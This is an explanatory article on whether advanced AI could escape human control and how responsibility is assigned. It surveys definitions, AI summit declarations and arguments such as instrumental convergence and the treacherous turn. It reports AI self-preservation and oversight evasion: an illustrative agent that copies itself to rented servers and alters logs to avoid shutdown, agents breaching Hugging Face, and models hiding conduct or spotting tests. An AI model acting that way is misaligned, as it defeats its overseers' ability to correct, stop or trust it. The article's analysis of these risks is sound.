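# Whether advanced AI could overpower humans, and where human responsibility fits

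## What it would mean for AI to overpower humans

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly work as *AI agents*, which plan and take actions with tools, such as running code or using websites, under limited supervision. Some researchers and governments warn that such systems could act outside human control and override human decisions, an outcome usually called *loss of control*. Others respond that AI's behavior results from what people build, permit and neglect, so attention should go to human choices and the people responsible for them.

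The disagreement involves two questions. The first is what AI systems could do, which is a matter of engineering and forecasting. The second is who has a duty to prevent the harm and who must answer for it afterwards. Answering one question does not settle the other, just as a dam can burst even though its engineers did everything right, or hold even though nobody ever inspected it.

People who ask whether AI could overpower humans often also ask what humans are responsible for. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reported the British politician Andy Burnham's concern that recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) could take humans out of the loop. His warning came with a call for governments to reach an international agreement urgently. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts appointed by the UN General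 Assembly, also addressed both questions in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel examined how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Its immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions.

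### Defining loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was written with guidance from more than 100 experts. It describes loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that grew out of an international conference, describes advanced systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The UN panel describes loss of control as a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or ...".

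The definitions differ mainly on whether a loss of control can be reversible. Suppose engineers become unable to direct an agent on Friday but shut it down without much trouble on Monday. They lost control for a weekend under the UN panel's definition, but not under the other two, because they had a way to regain it. The word "anyone's" also excludes misuse. If a thief steals an AI system and it follows the thief's orders, its developer has lost it, but a human still controls it. Misuse may be just as dangerous, but it calls for different remedies.

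Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reviewed the literature and found no agreed definition of loss of control. Some writers require a machine more intelligent than humans, while others require only a sufficiently capable one. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal extends the term to a system that deviates from rules its operators set, which would include much ordinary misbehavior. Stix and colleagues worry that loose usage will produce false alarms and leave people unable to recognize real warning signs. They propose grading events by severity and by how hard they are to interrupt. A *deviation* causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain, *bounded* loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, and *strict* loss of control is permanent and results in human extinction.

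In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that most writing on the subject never defines control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, because disruption alone may put their goals out of reach. This correction is useful but makes the concept very broad, and Chin and colleagues accept that such loss of control has been possible for a long time. A narrower definition works better for the severe cases that worry governments: people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop one or more AI systems, and regaining control is very costly or impossible.

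### Active loss, passive loss and ordinary malfunction

Humans can lose control of AI in two ways. In *active* loss of control, AI systems act to undermine human control. In *passive* loss of control, people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer control the outcome, even though no system resists them. Song and colleagues define loss of control to include both forms. Bengio and colleagues limit their main analysis to the active form and discuss over-reliance on AI mostly under human autonomy.

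An imaginary supermarket chain that uses AI to order its stock can illustrate the difference.

- **Malfunction.** The system misreads a decimal point and sends 4,000 pineapples to one small shop. The manager telephones head office, a technician corrects the error, and the chain sells cheap pineapples for a week.
- **Passive loss.** The system orders well, so the chain lets its human buyers go. Its suppliers do the same. Ten years later the managers dislike what the system stocks and the prices it pays. They still have an off switch, but if they use it the shelves will be empty within days, and nobody remembers how to do the ordering.
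- **Active loss.** The managers decide to replace the system. Before the switch-off date it copies itself to rented servers, alters the logs that would reveal the copy, and goes on placing orders.

One chain's trouble would hardly count as humanity losing control. The same patterns in power grids, banking or armed forces might.

The pineapples are a mere malfunction mainly because people easily put things right, and less because the cause was innocent. Stix and colleagues point out that a "pure malfunction", with no conflicting goal behind it, could also set off a loss of control if the system already had enough access and power when it failed. Ensuring that AI systems have the right goals would therefore not remove that danger.

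### Three conditions for severe active loss

Bengio and colleagues identify three factors that would have to be present together.

The first is *sufficient capability*. A system would need to make and carry out long plans, evade monitoring, and keep running when people tried to stop it. Their list of relevant abilities also includes deception, persuasion, self-replication and *situational awareness*, which means using information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. They define all of these by a system's observable outputs and effects, without assuming that it is conscious.

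A *harmful propensity* is also necessary, because a system that can undermine control may have no tendency to do so. Someone could design or instruct a system to undermine control, but the more common worry is *misalignment*, an AI system's tendency to pursue goals that conflict with the intentions of the people responsible for it. Song and colleagues note that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's most capable systems have. In practice, researchers infer a goal from a pattern of behavior, much as people say a chess program is trying to win a rook.

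The remaining factor is a *deployment environment* that gives the system an opportunity to act. Bengio and colleagues divide this into how critical the surrounding systems are, which channels the AI system can access, and what it has permission to do. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing can create new computing resources for itself, but a customer service chatbot has no such opportunity, whatever its propensities.

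In February 2026, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems then lacked the necessary capability. In September, Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, said that all three conditions had been present together in the OpenAI incident.

The deployment environment is the only factor that people decide directly. Someone chooses whether to connect a model to a payment system, for example, and can later disconnect it. Stix and colleagues therefore focus their practical advice on the environment, since scientists understand capabilities and propensities poorly. They recommend measures such as giving each system only the permissions its task requires. They also warn that a future system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more. People keep control of the environment only while they understand what they are granting.

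### Why makers cannot fully predict a model

Capability and propensity are also human products, but developers shape them indirectly, through training. A *model* is the trained program at the core of an AI system. Its developers start with a mathematical function containing a vast number of adjustable numbers, which are more or less random at first, rather than writing out its behavior as a list of rules.

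In *pretraining*, a computer feeds this function passages from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. The function outputs a guess at what comes next. An automatic procedure then shifts all the numbers slightly, in whatever direction would have improved the guess, and repeats this many times until the guesses are very good. In *post-training*, which follows, the model answers questions or attempts tasks, people or automatic graders score the results, and further small shifts to the numbers make high-scoring behavior more likely.

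Developers choose the data, scoring and procedure used to train a model, but not the parameters that training produces. They cannot reliably predict from those parameters what the model will do in a new situation. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways misalignment can result.

One is *goal misspecification*, where the score is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. In one experiment, researchers trained AI systems with feedback that rewarded human evaluators' approval of their answers. The systems became better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

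The other is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a model learns the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old location. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned identical scores during training, so the researchers could not have determined from the scores which of the two the agent was learning.

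Testing catches some of these faults, but testers can only sample the situations a model will encounter. Song and colleagues describe a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a fault people discovered only after its release. Bengio and colleagues add that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, so good behavior in tests is weaker evidence than it used to be.

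### Three senses of responsibility

If a model's makers cannot fully predict how it will behave, it is less obvious what they are responsible for. "Responsible" has at least three meanings, and people often shift between them when arguing about AI.

*Causal* responsibility means having contributed to an outcome. *Moral* responsibility means deserving blame or praise for it, and usually requires that a person could have known what might happen and could have acted otherwise. *Legal* responsibility means having to answer for it under the law. It includes *liability*, a duty to pay for or otherwise answer for harm. A driver who has a first, unforeseeable seizure and hits a parked car has caused the damage. Few people would blame the driver, and the law may or may not require the driver to pay.

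Suppose the supermarket's agent wipes a supplier's records. The developer trained the model, the chain gave it permission to delete files, and an employee dismissed a warning. All three helped cause the loss, and so did the agent. Blame depends on what each person knew and could have done. The developer may have tested the model carefully and found nothing, and the employee may have seen forty false warnings that morning. Nobody may have had enough knowledge or control to be fairly blamed, which philosophers call a *responsibility gap*. Proponents of meaningful human control want to design systems to prevent such gaps.

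Legislators can still hold someone liable who isn't morally to blame, as they do when they make an employer pay for an employee's mistake. But they need to know whom to hold liable, which Bengio and colleagues consider an open problem for policymakers, especially when several agents interact and investigators struggle to establish when and how the failure occurred.

### An old dispute

In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the mathematician Alan Turing supposed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible. He reasoned that they would soon outstrip human powers because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

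The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that far surpassed every human at such work could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good (1962) wanted there eventually to be only one machine "oracle", controlled by the United Nations, in case several came into conflict. He guessed it would arrive in 1978.

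A sharp early exchange took place in the journal *Science* in 1960. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued from machines' speed and did not assume they were cleverer than people. A machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it is doing it, and human criticism may then be ineffective "until long after it is relevant". One of his examples was a machine that plans wars by the rules of a war game. If the rules for victory don't match what a country really wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Present-day researchers would call this goal misspecification.

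Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written a checkers program that learned to play better than he did, replied to Wiener's warnings in September. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, except for occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that nobody put in. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel's opinion of the warnings did not soften, and he later wrote in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

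Wiener and Samuel were largely answering different questions. Wiener asked whether people could step in before the damage, and Samuel asked where a machine's purposes come from. Even if Samuel was right that machines have no will of their own, a machine could still act too fast for its operators to stop it, as Wiener feared. Modern training also makes Samuel's premise harder to defend. The coin-seeking agent's behavior followed from procedures its programmers specified, so Samuel could still say that people caused it. But it is much harder to say that they intended it, since none of them meant for the agent to ignore the coin.

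Samuel's reply still has its appeal. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) dismisses talk of agents "going rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures many important issues. Wiener might have partly agreed. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said there was definitely a danger of machines getting the upper hand over people, but that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness" on people's part.

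## What summit and policy declarations say about control and responsibility

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. In November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, held a separate, smaller meeting in Paris that produced its own declaration.

The UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and ministers in South Korea issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). For the next two summits, the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris statement and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the New Delhi Declaration, each with a list of signers. The newest text is the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026),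 better known as the Paris Call.

| Text | Signers | AI escaping human control | Who is responsible | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China; New Zealand joined in 2024 | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Everyone has a role; frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" | No |
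| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | Models that could "evade human oversight" | Developers have a "particular responsibility"; governments set up frameworks for managing risk | No |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China but not the US or UK | Nothing | Nobody in particular | No |
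| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US and China | Nothing | Nobody in particular | No; its measures are "voluntary and non-binding" |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies, without the US or China | "Loss of control", as a risk of growing autonomy or misalignment | All actors according to their role; developers promise shutdown mechanisms | No; signers "commit", but there are no penalties |

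None of the five is a treaty, so a government that ignores one breaks its word but no law.

### Bletchley and Seoul

The countries at Bletchley were most concerned about *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They saw substantial risks from intentional misuse and from "unintended issues of control". They agreed that these risks arise partly because nobody fully understands what such models can do, which makes the models hard to predict. They accepted that the resulting harm could be catastrophic.

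The declaration uses the mild phrase "issues of control" and never the words "loss of control". But in its chair's statement, the UK government reported that summit participants found the potential harms from misuse and loss of control "particularly pressing", along with possible leaps in capability. The softer wording may have helped 28 countries agree on a single text.

The signers were firmer about responsibility. They wanted companies that build unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems to make them safe, including through testing and evaluation. This is a duty to prevent harm, and the signers said little about who must answer for harm afterwards, beyond encouraging developers to be accountable for their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

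Six months later, the ministers in Seoul described the danger much more concretely. They recognized that severe risks could come from a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying or adapting itself without explicit human permission. The imaginary supermarket system that copied itself to rented servers would fit this description well. The ministers put such behavior on the same level as helping non-state groups build chemical or biological weapons.

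The ministers' criteria for assessing a model included its capabilities, its propensities and the context of its deployment, which are close to the three factors that Bengio and colleagues set out in 2026. They proposed "meaningful human oversight" as a safeguard. *Human oversight* means that people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. The ministers reaffirmed that developers have a particular responsibility for safety, and said their own governments would set up frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models available in their countries.

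The countries also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. It listed evasion of human oversight among the risks the thresholds might cover.

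### Paris and New Delhi

The statement from the February 2025 Paris summit contains no thresholds. TVC News reported that governments and AI companies had agreed to define red lines at the summit, but that Paris "went the other way". Anthropic called the event a "missed opportunity".

The Paris signers had other priorities, such as narrowing digital divides, avoiding market concentration, and studying AI's effects on jobs and energy use. On trust and safety, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep addressing only one risk, AI's threat to the integrity of information. They did not mention human oversight or give developers any special duty.

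The US and the UK did not sign the statement. According to TVC News, a spokesperson for the British prime minister said that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on the harder questions of national security. ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025) counted 60 countries and organizations as signers, which matches the Canadian list of 58 countries and two organizations. Climate Action reported 61 countries and the same two organizations.

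In September 2025, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly, with support from more than 300 prominent figures, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. They warned that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities and urged governments to agree on international limits.

The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 is vaguer still. It is organized around seven "chakras", or pillars, including skills, scientific research, energy efficiency and wider access to computing. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, while "risk", "safety", "control" and "accountability" never appear. The signers came closest to a warning when they noted that it "remains important" to understand AI's potential security aspects better. Critics complained that the declaration was too generic, and it is hard to disagree, since a government could endorse all of it without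 changing anything it does.

The declaration can be defended in part. Many of the countries that endorsed it build no frontier models, and for them a shortage of computing power and trained people is a more immediate problem than an AI system that resists shutdown. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, told Kawamori (2026), in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*, that developing countries fear they may fall too far behind to catch up. The endorsers also include Iran and Israel, Russia and Ukraine, and the US and Cuba, and it would have been surprising if those governments had agreed on anything sharper.

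Reports differ on how many countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave the number as 88 on the day the summit closed. The Indian ministry's list now has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Two or four governments probably added their names after the summit, depending on whether the 88 included the two organizations.

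The day before the summit adopted the declaration, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told an audience there that "we totally reject global governance of AI". ThePrint reported that he argued AI could not lead to a brighter future under bureaucratic oversight and centralized control. The US could still endorse the declaration without much awkwardness because the declaration did not establish any global governance of AI.

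### Control returns to the agenda

By September 2026, the UN panel had examined the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and heads of government were reporting behavior that ministers in Seoul had described as something a model might do. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) said that capable AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards" and exploiting vulnerabilities. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed the call, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. They wanted mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body.

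The Paris Call followed on November 9. Its signers, including OpenAI and Hugging Face, named "loss of control" as a risk that arises from growing autonomy or misalignment. They agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results. They also recognized the value of sharing timely information about serious "AI control incidents".

The Paris Call is also the only one of the five texts to discuss at any length what happens after something goes wrong. Its signers affirmed that every actor is responsible according to its role. Policymakers recognized that the law should clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders, to protect the people harmed and to give AI companies legal certainty. The signers did not decide who should pay, which leaves that decision to legislators.

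Developers promised "fail-safe mechanisms" to shut down model operations, including during training and internal use. This goes beyond anything in the earlier summit texts, but it covers only operations "within their control". That limit is natural, since nobody can switch off a computer they cannot reach, but in the worst cases of active loss of control, the system is running on a computer its developer cannot reach. A shutdown mechanism helps before a model copies itself to someone else's servers, but afterwards people would need other ways to stop it, and other people's cooperation.

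The commitment to outside testing is even weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA argued the declaration lacks force. The declaration contains no shared limits on risk, so two companies could both honor it while disagreeing about when a model is too dangerous to use.

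Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies among the signers, while the Dutch government lists nine of each. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch figures are probably more reliable, since they come from a government that signed. Nobody disputes that the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

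### Did the summits stop naming loss of control?

People who follow these meetings are about half right when they say that governments drifted from naming loss of control to using general language about trust, choice and benefit.

Ministers at the Seoul summit wrote about AI models that deceive people and replicate themselves. Nine months later, the Paris signers did not mention such behavior. The New Delhi signers did not use the word "risk" and wrote that "the choices that we make today" would shape the world of future generations, and that trustworthy AI would maximize benefits. The organizers also changed the event's name, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and then the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

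The first and most recent statements fit this pattern less well. The Bletchley Declaration does not use the phrase "loss of control", and it opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities". Later summits kept the talk of trust and benefit that was there from the start, but stopped mentioning the hazard. Since September 2026, a smaller group of governments has been naming the hazard again, more plainly than anyone did at Bletchley.

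When governments stopped writing about AI evading oversight, they also stopped mentioning the special responsibility of developers. Both disappeared from the texts at the same summit, and both returned in the Paris Call. Governments, at least, have not treated the two concerns as rivals. They assigned someone a duty to deal with the danger when they took it seriously, since there was no obvious duty to assign if the danger was left out.

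It is less clear why the texts became vaguer. Each host chose its own themes, and each of the two vaguer texts had far more signers than the one before it, which makes bland wording more likely. The five texts show a trade-off between who signs and how strong the wording is. Tammsaar told Kawamori that frontier developers are concentrated in two countries, the US and China. The Bletchley text is the only one of the five that both raises the problem of control and was signed by both countries, and it states the problem in the mildest form.

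### The UN Secretary-General's call

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has sought a broad agreement with stronger terms. In a September 2026 speech, he listed "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats facing the world, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also told governments to assume their responsibilities, saying that a government's first duty is to protect its citizens. He doubted that companies or countries could solve the problem by pausing on their own, arguing that voluntary pauses would fail if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied.

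On November 23, at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked UN member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries can learn from each other's accidents, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) quoted him as saying at the summit, "We must ensure that our ability to govern the technology evolves just as quickly."

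Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The summit's formal document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Poorer countries had similarly shaped the New Delhi agenda, but the Bridgetown meeting produced both their demand for access to AI and the demand for human control.

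The next day Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers of those technologies to account, and he argued that the same standard must apply to AI. He also warned against letting AI become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability" in war, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). An officer who blames the targeting software for a strike on the wrong building is using this alibi. Guterres therefore fears both runaway AI and people using talk of autonomous machines to excuse themselves, and these fears are compatible.

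The call is not binding, and Guterres's term ends on December 31, 2026, eleven months before the deadline. His successor will have to pursue it with member states including the US, whose officials reject global governance of AI on principle.

### Statements from outside government

Scientists, campaigners and religious figures, who do not need 90 governments to approve their statements, have been blunter. Several of their statements warn about losing control of AI and demand that people answer for what it does.

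In 2025 an independent roundtable of scholars and technology leaders addressed *Fraternity in the age of AI* to Pope Leo XIV and to global leaders. They insisted that AI "must remain under human control" and wanted the law to prohibit both "building uncontrollable systems" and "over-delegating decisions". These two prohibitions cover active and passive loss of control in a single sentence, which no summit text does. They also wanted to ban developing *superintelligence*, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public clearly consents.

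The roundtable's members also wrote that only humans have moral and legal agency, and that AI systems must remain "legal objects, never subjects". They assigned responsibility to developers, vendors, companies, deployers, users, institutes and governments. That list rules out blaming the machine, but it gives a judge less help in deciding which of the seven should be held liable, and a party that shares responsibility with six others may not feel it strongly. To enforce their principles, the members asked for a binding treaty and an oversight institution with real powers.

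*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is more specific. It begins with a section on keeping humans in charge and ends with one on the responsibility of AI companies. Its signers want powerful systems to have an off switch, and they oppose any design that lets a system replicate itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown. Their two conditions for superintelligence match the roundtable's almost word for word. Supporters include Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, the former Obama adviser Susan Rice, the Microsoft executive Mustafa Suleyman, 904 other people and 313 organizations.

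The signers want developers and deployers to be liable for defects and inadequate safety controls, with time limits long enough to catch harms that emerge slowly. They also want executives to face criminal penalties if their systems cause catastrophic harm. When an AI system does harm, they say, it should be possible to find out "why as well as who is responsible". This last demand connects control and responsibility. If engineers cannot reconstruct why an agent deleted a hospital's records, they will struggle to prevent a repeat, and a court will struggle to decide who was at fault.

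The signers also ask for "meaningful human control", meaning that people have the authority and capacity to understand, guide and override AI systems. Philosophers often use the phrase for a stricter standard, under which a system must respond to human reasons and its actions must trace back to a person who can understand and answer for them. An off switch could meet much of the signers' definition but very little of this stricter one.

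A poll of 1,004 likely American voters accompanies the declaration. Given a choice, 80% chose humans in charge with strong oversight and limits, and 10% chose fast, lightly regulated AI. This margin probably overstates support for oversight, because few people would reject an option that includes "humans in charge". Two other results are more informative: 72% believed AI companies should be legally responsible for harms, and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. With majorities that large, many voters must have held both views.

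The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, supported the declaration's spirit but published its own supplement. The institute wanted workers to help decide how AI is developed and used, and it warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable.

Nobel laureates and others meeting at a Vatican estate in July 2026 adopted what became known as the Rome Declaration. In the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), they opposed fully automated recursive self-improvement unless people can monitor it and, if necessary, halt it. They also proposed that developers publish the principles that guide their models' behavior and be liable if the models don't follow them.

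This proposal allows for the fact that developers cannot fully predict how a model will behave. A company would be liable for its model's misbehavior even if it never intended it. One weakness is that companies would write the principles themselves, so a company could limit its liability by promising very little. The laureates partly guard against this by asking that AI also be in line with humanity's interests, international law and human rights, but they attach liability only to the published principles.

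In November 2026, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group published *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement issued through the Ethics Advice Mechanism. They judged that traditional guard rails "no longer suffice". In their view, lower-risk uses of AI could go ahead faster, while highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse uses need stronger testing and human oversight. They worried about society's growing dependence on AI, which is closer to passive than to active loss of control. They also wanted Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that build them, while safeguarding democratic accountability. The Commission does not have to follow their advice.

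Two other statements concentrate on control. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese and Western scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, warned that future systems might act against their operators' wishes without the operators knowing. They asked governments to make developers responsible for showing that their systems are safe, and to agree on red lines that countries could verify. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute released the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence that October. It does not mention responsibility, but calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable.

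The Elders, a group of former national leaders, emphasized government responsibility instead. In March, they and several AI researchers issued *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026). They wrote that "there is nothing inevitable about how AI develops", and they rejected claims that governments cannot regulate it. Their urgent concerns were AI in weapons, mass surveillance, discrimination, and data centers' use of energy and water. They did not mention loss of control. Yet Bengio signed this declaration in the same month as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, and so did Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has warned for years about machines with the wrong objectives. Both seem to have thought they could call for government action without giving up their concern about loss of control.

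### Ultimate responsibility and nuclear weapons

Governments had accepted the principle of human responsibility well before the summits began. In 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. They agreed that an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability, and that people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political understanding with no treaty or inspections, but it came from two countries that have had trouble signing the same text about frontier AI. Guterres and the Nobel laureates have made the same demand. The laureates also noted that AI built into nuclear systems leaves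 little time for human judgment in a crisis. A president who has four minutes to accept or reject a computer's warning still makes the decision, but may be unable to judge whether the warning is correct.

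## The view that AI systems could take control from humans

The declarations that name loss of control give few reasons for expecting it. The reasoning comes from a much smaller group of writers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), Stuart Russell in *Human Compatible* (2019), and Yoshua Bengio in an essay, *How Rogue AIs May Arise* (2023). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the bluntest version, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They disagree about how likely the outcome is, but they share an argument with four premises:

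1. AI systems can come to exceed human ability at the kinds of work that bring power.
2. The goals that training produces may differ from the goals developers intended.
3. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and by staying switched on.
4. A capable enough system with such a goal could resist correction and win.

Nothing here requires a machine to be conscious or to dislike anybody.

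### The case, premise by premise

Bengio reasons that because brains are biological machines, nothing in physics rules out building a machine of equal intelligence. A computer that learned as well as a person would have large advantages, since its owners could run a million copies and pass on what one copy learned to the rest. The abilities that matter most are those that bring power in today's world. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists scientific research, engineering, persuasion and military strategy among its examples.

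This premise is easier to accept than it was when Bostrom wrote. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that models are "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) writes that recursive self-improvement, the process Good described in 1965, was an abstract and futuristic idea until recently, but that today's models are good enough at programming, mathematics and research to make it plausible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the improvement could run through a whole research operation of people, AI agents and computing equipment, rather than one program rewriting itself. A model that helps with research is therefore some evidence for recursive self-improvement, but doesn't prove that the process can sustain itself.

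The coin-seeking agent that went to the wrong spot is a small example of training that produced an unintended goal. Yudkowsky and Soares give a much larger example from evolution. Natural selection favored humans who left descendants, but it produced a species that likes sweet food and sex, and that invented artificial sweeteners and contraception once it could. Liking sugar and leaving descendants went together in the environment where humans evolved, but no longer did once humans gained the power to change it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that what an AI model learns to pursue will similarly fit its developers' wishes in training, but may fit them very badly once the model has many more options.

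The comparison between evolution and AI training is imperfect because developers constantly test and retrain their models, while evolution involved no deliberate inspection or correction. But developers can only correct the faults they find, and faults are harder to find in a model that can detect when it is being tested.

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. It is his answer to the common objection that a really intelligent machine would realize its makers never wanted what it was doing. A machine might know exactly what its developers intended and have no tendency to do it, just as a good tax lawyer understands what the legislature meant to tax and uses that understanding to find the loophole. The thesis concerns only what is possible and gives no reason to think that a model trained on human writing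 and human feedback will end up with a strange goal, so the second premise has to rest on what is known about training.

The last premise is about a contest between people and a more capable system. Bostrom described a *treacherous turn*, in which a system behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it, and changes its behavior once they no longer can. Good behavior would then be poor evidence of good goals, and people might learn of the problem only when it was too late to fix. Yudkowsky and Soares compare people to an amateur playing a strong chess program, who can predict that the program will win but not how.

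As its proponents usually present it, the argument is weakest in the step from superior intelligence to control. In chess both sides see the whole board and start with equal pieces, but a new AI system starts with no army, factories or bank account. Critics doubt that intelligence alone would make up for that. Proponents reply that a system could acquire these things gradually, with the help of people who are paid, deceived or pleased with its work.

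An AI system could cause human extinction without wanting humans dead, as a side effect of a project that had nothing to do with people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Bostrom's argument that people consist of useful resources, "such as conveniently located atoms", and depend on many more. Russell compares humans' position to that of gorillas, whose survival now depends on what humans decide to do, although humans bear them no particular ill will.

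The writers draw different conclusions from these shared premises. Russell thinks engineers can avoid the problem by building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and they want governments to stop anyone from building it.

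### Instrumental goals

The third premise is supposed to hold for almost any goal. An *instrumental goal* is one pursued because it helps achieve many other goals. For example, most people want money, whether they hope to raise children or collect stamps. Bostrom argued in 2012 that some instrumental goals are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them, a claim known as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. His list included self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own abilities and acquiring resources.

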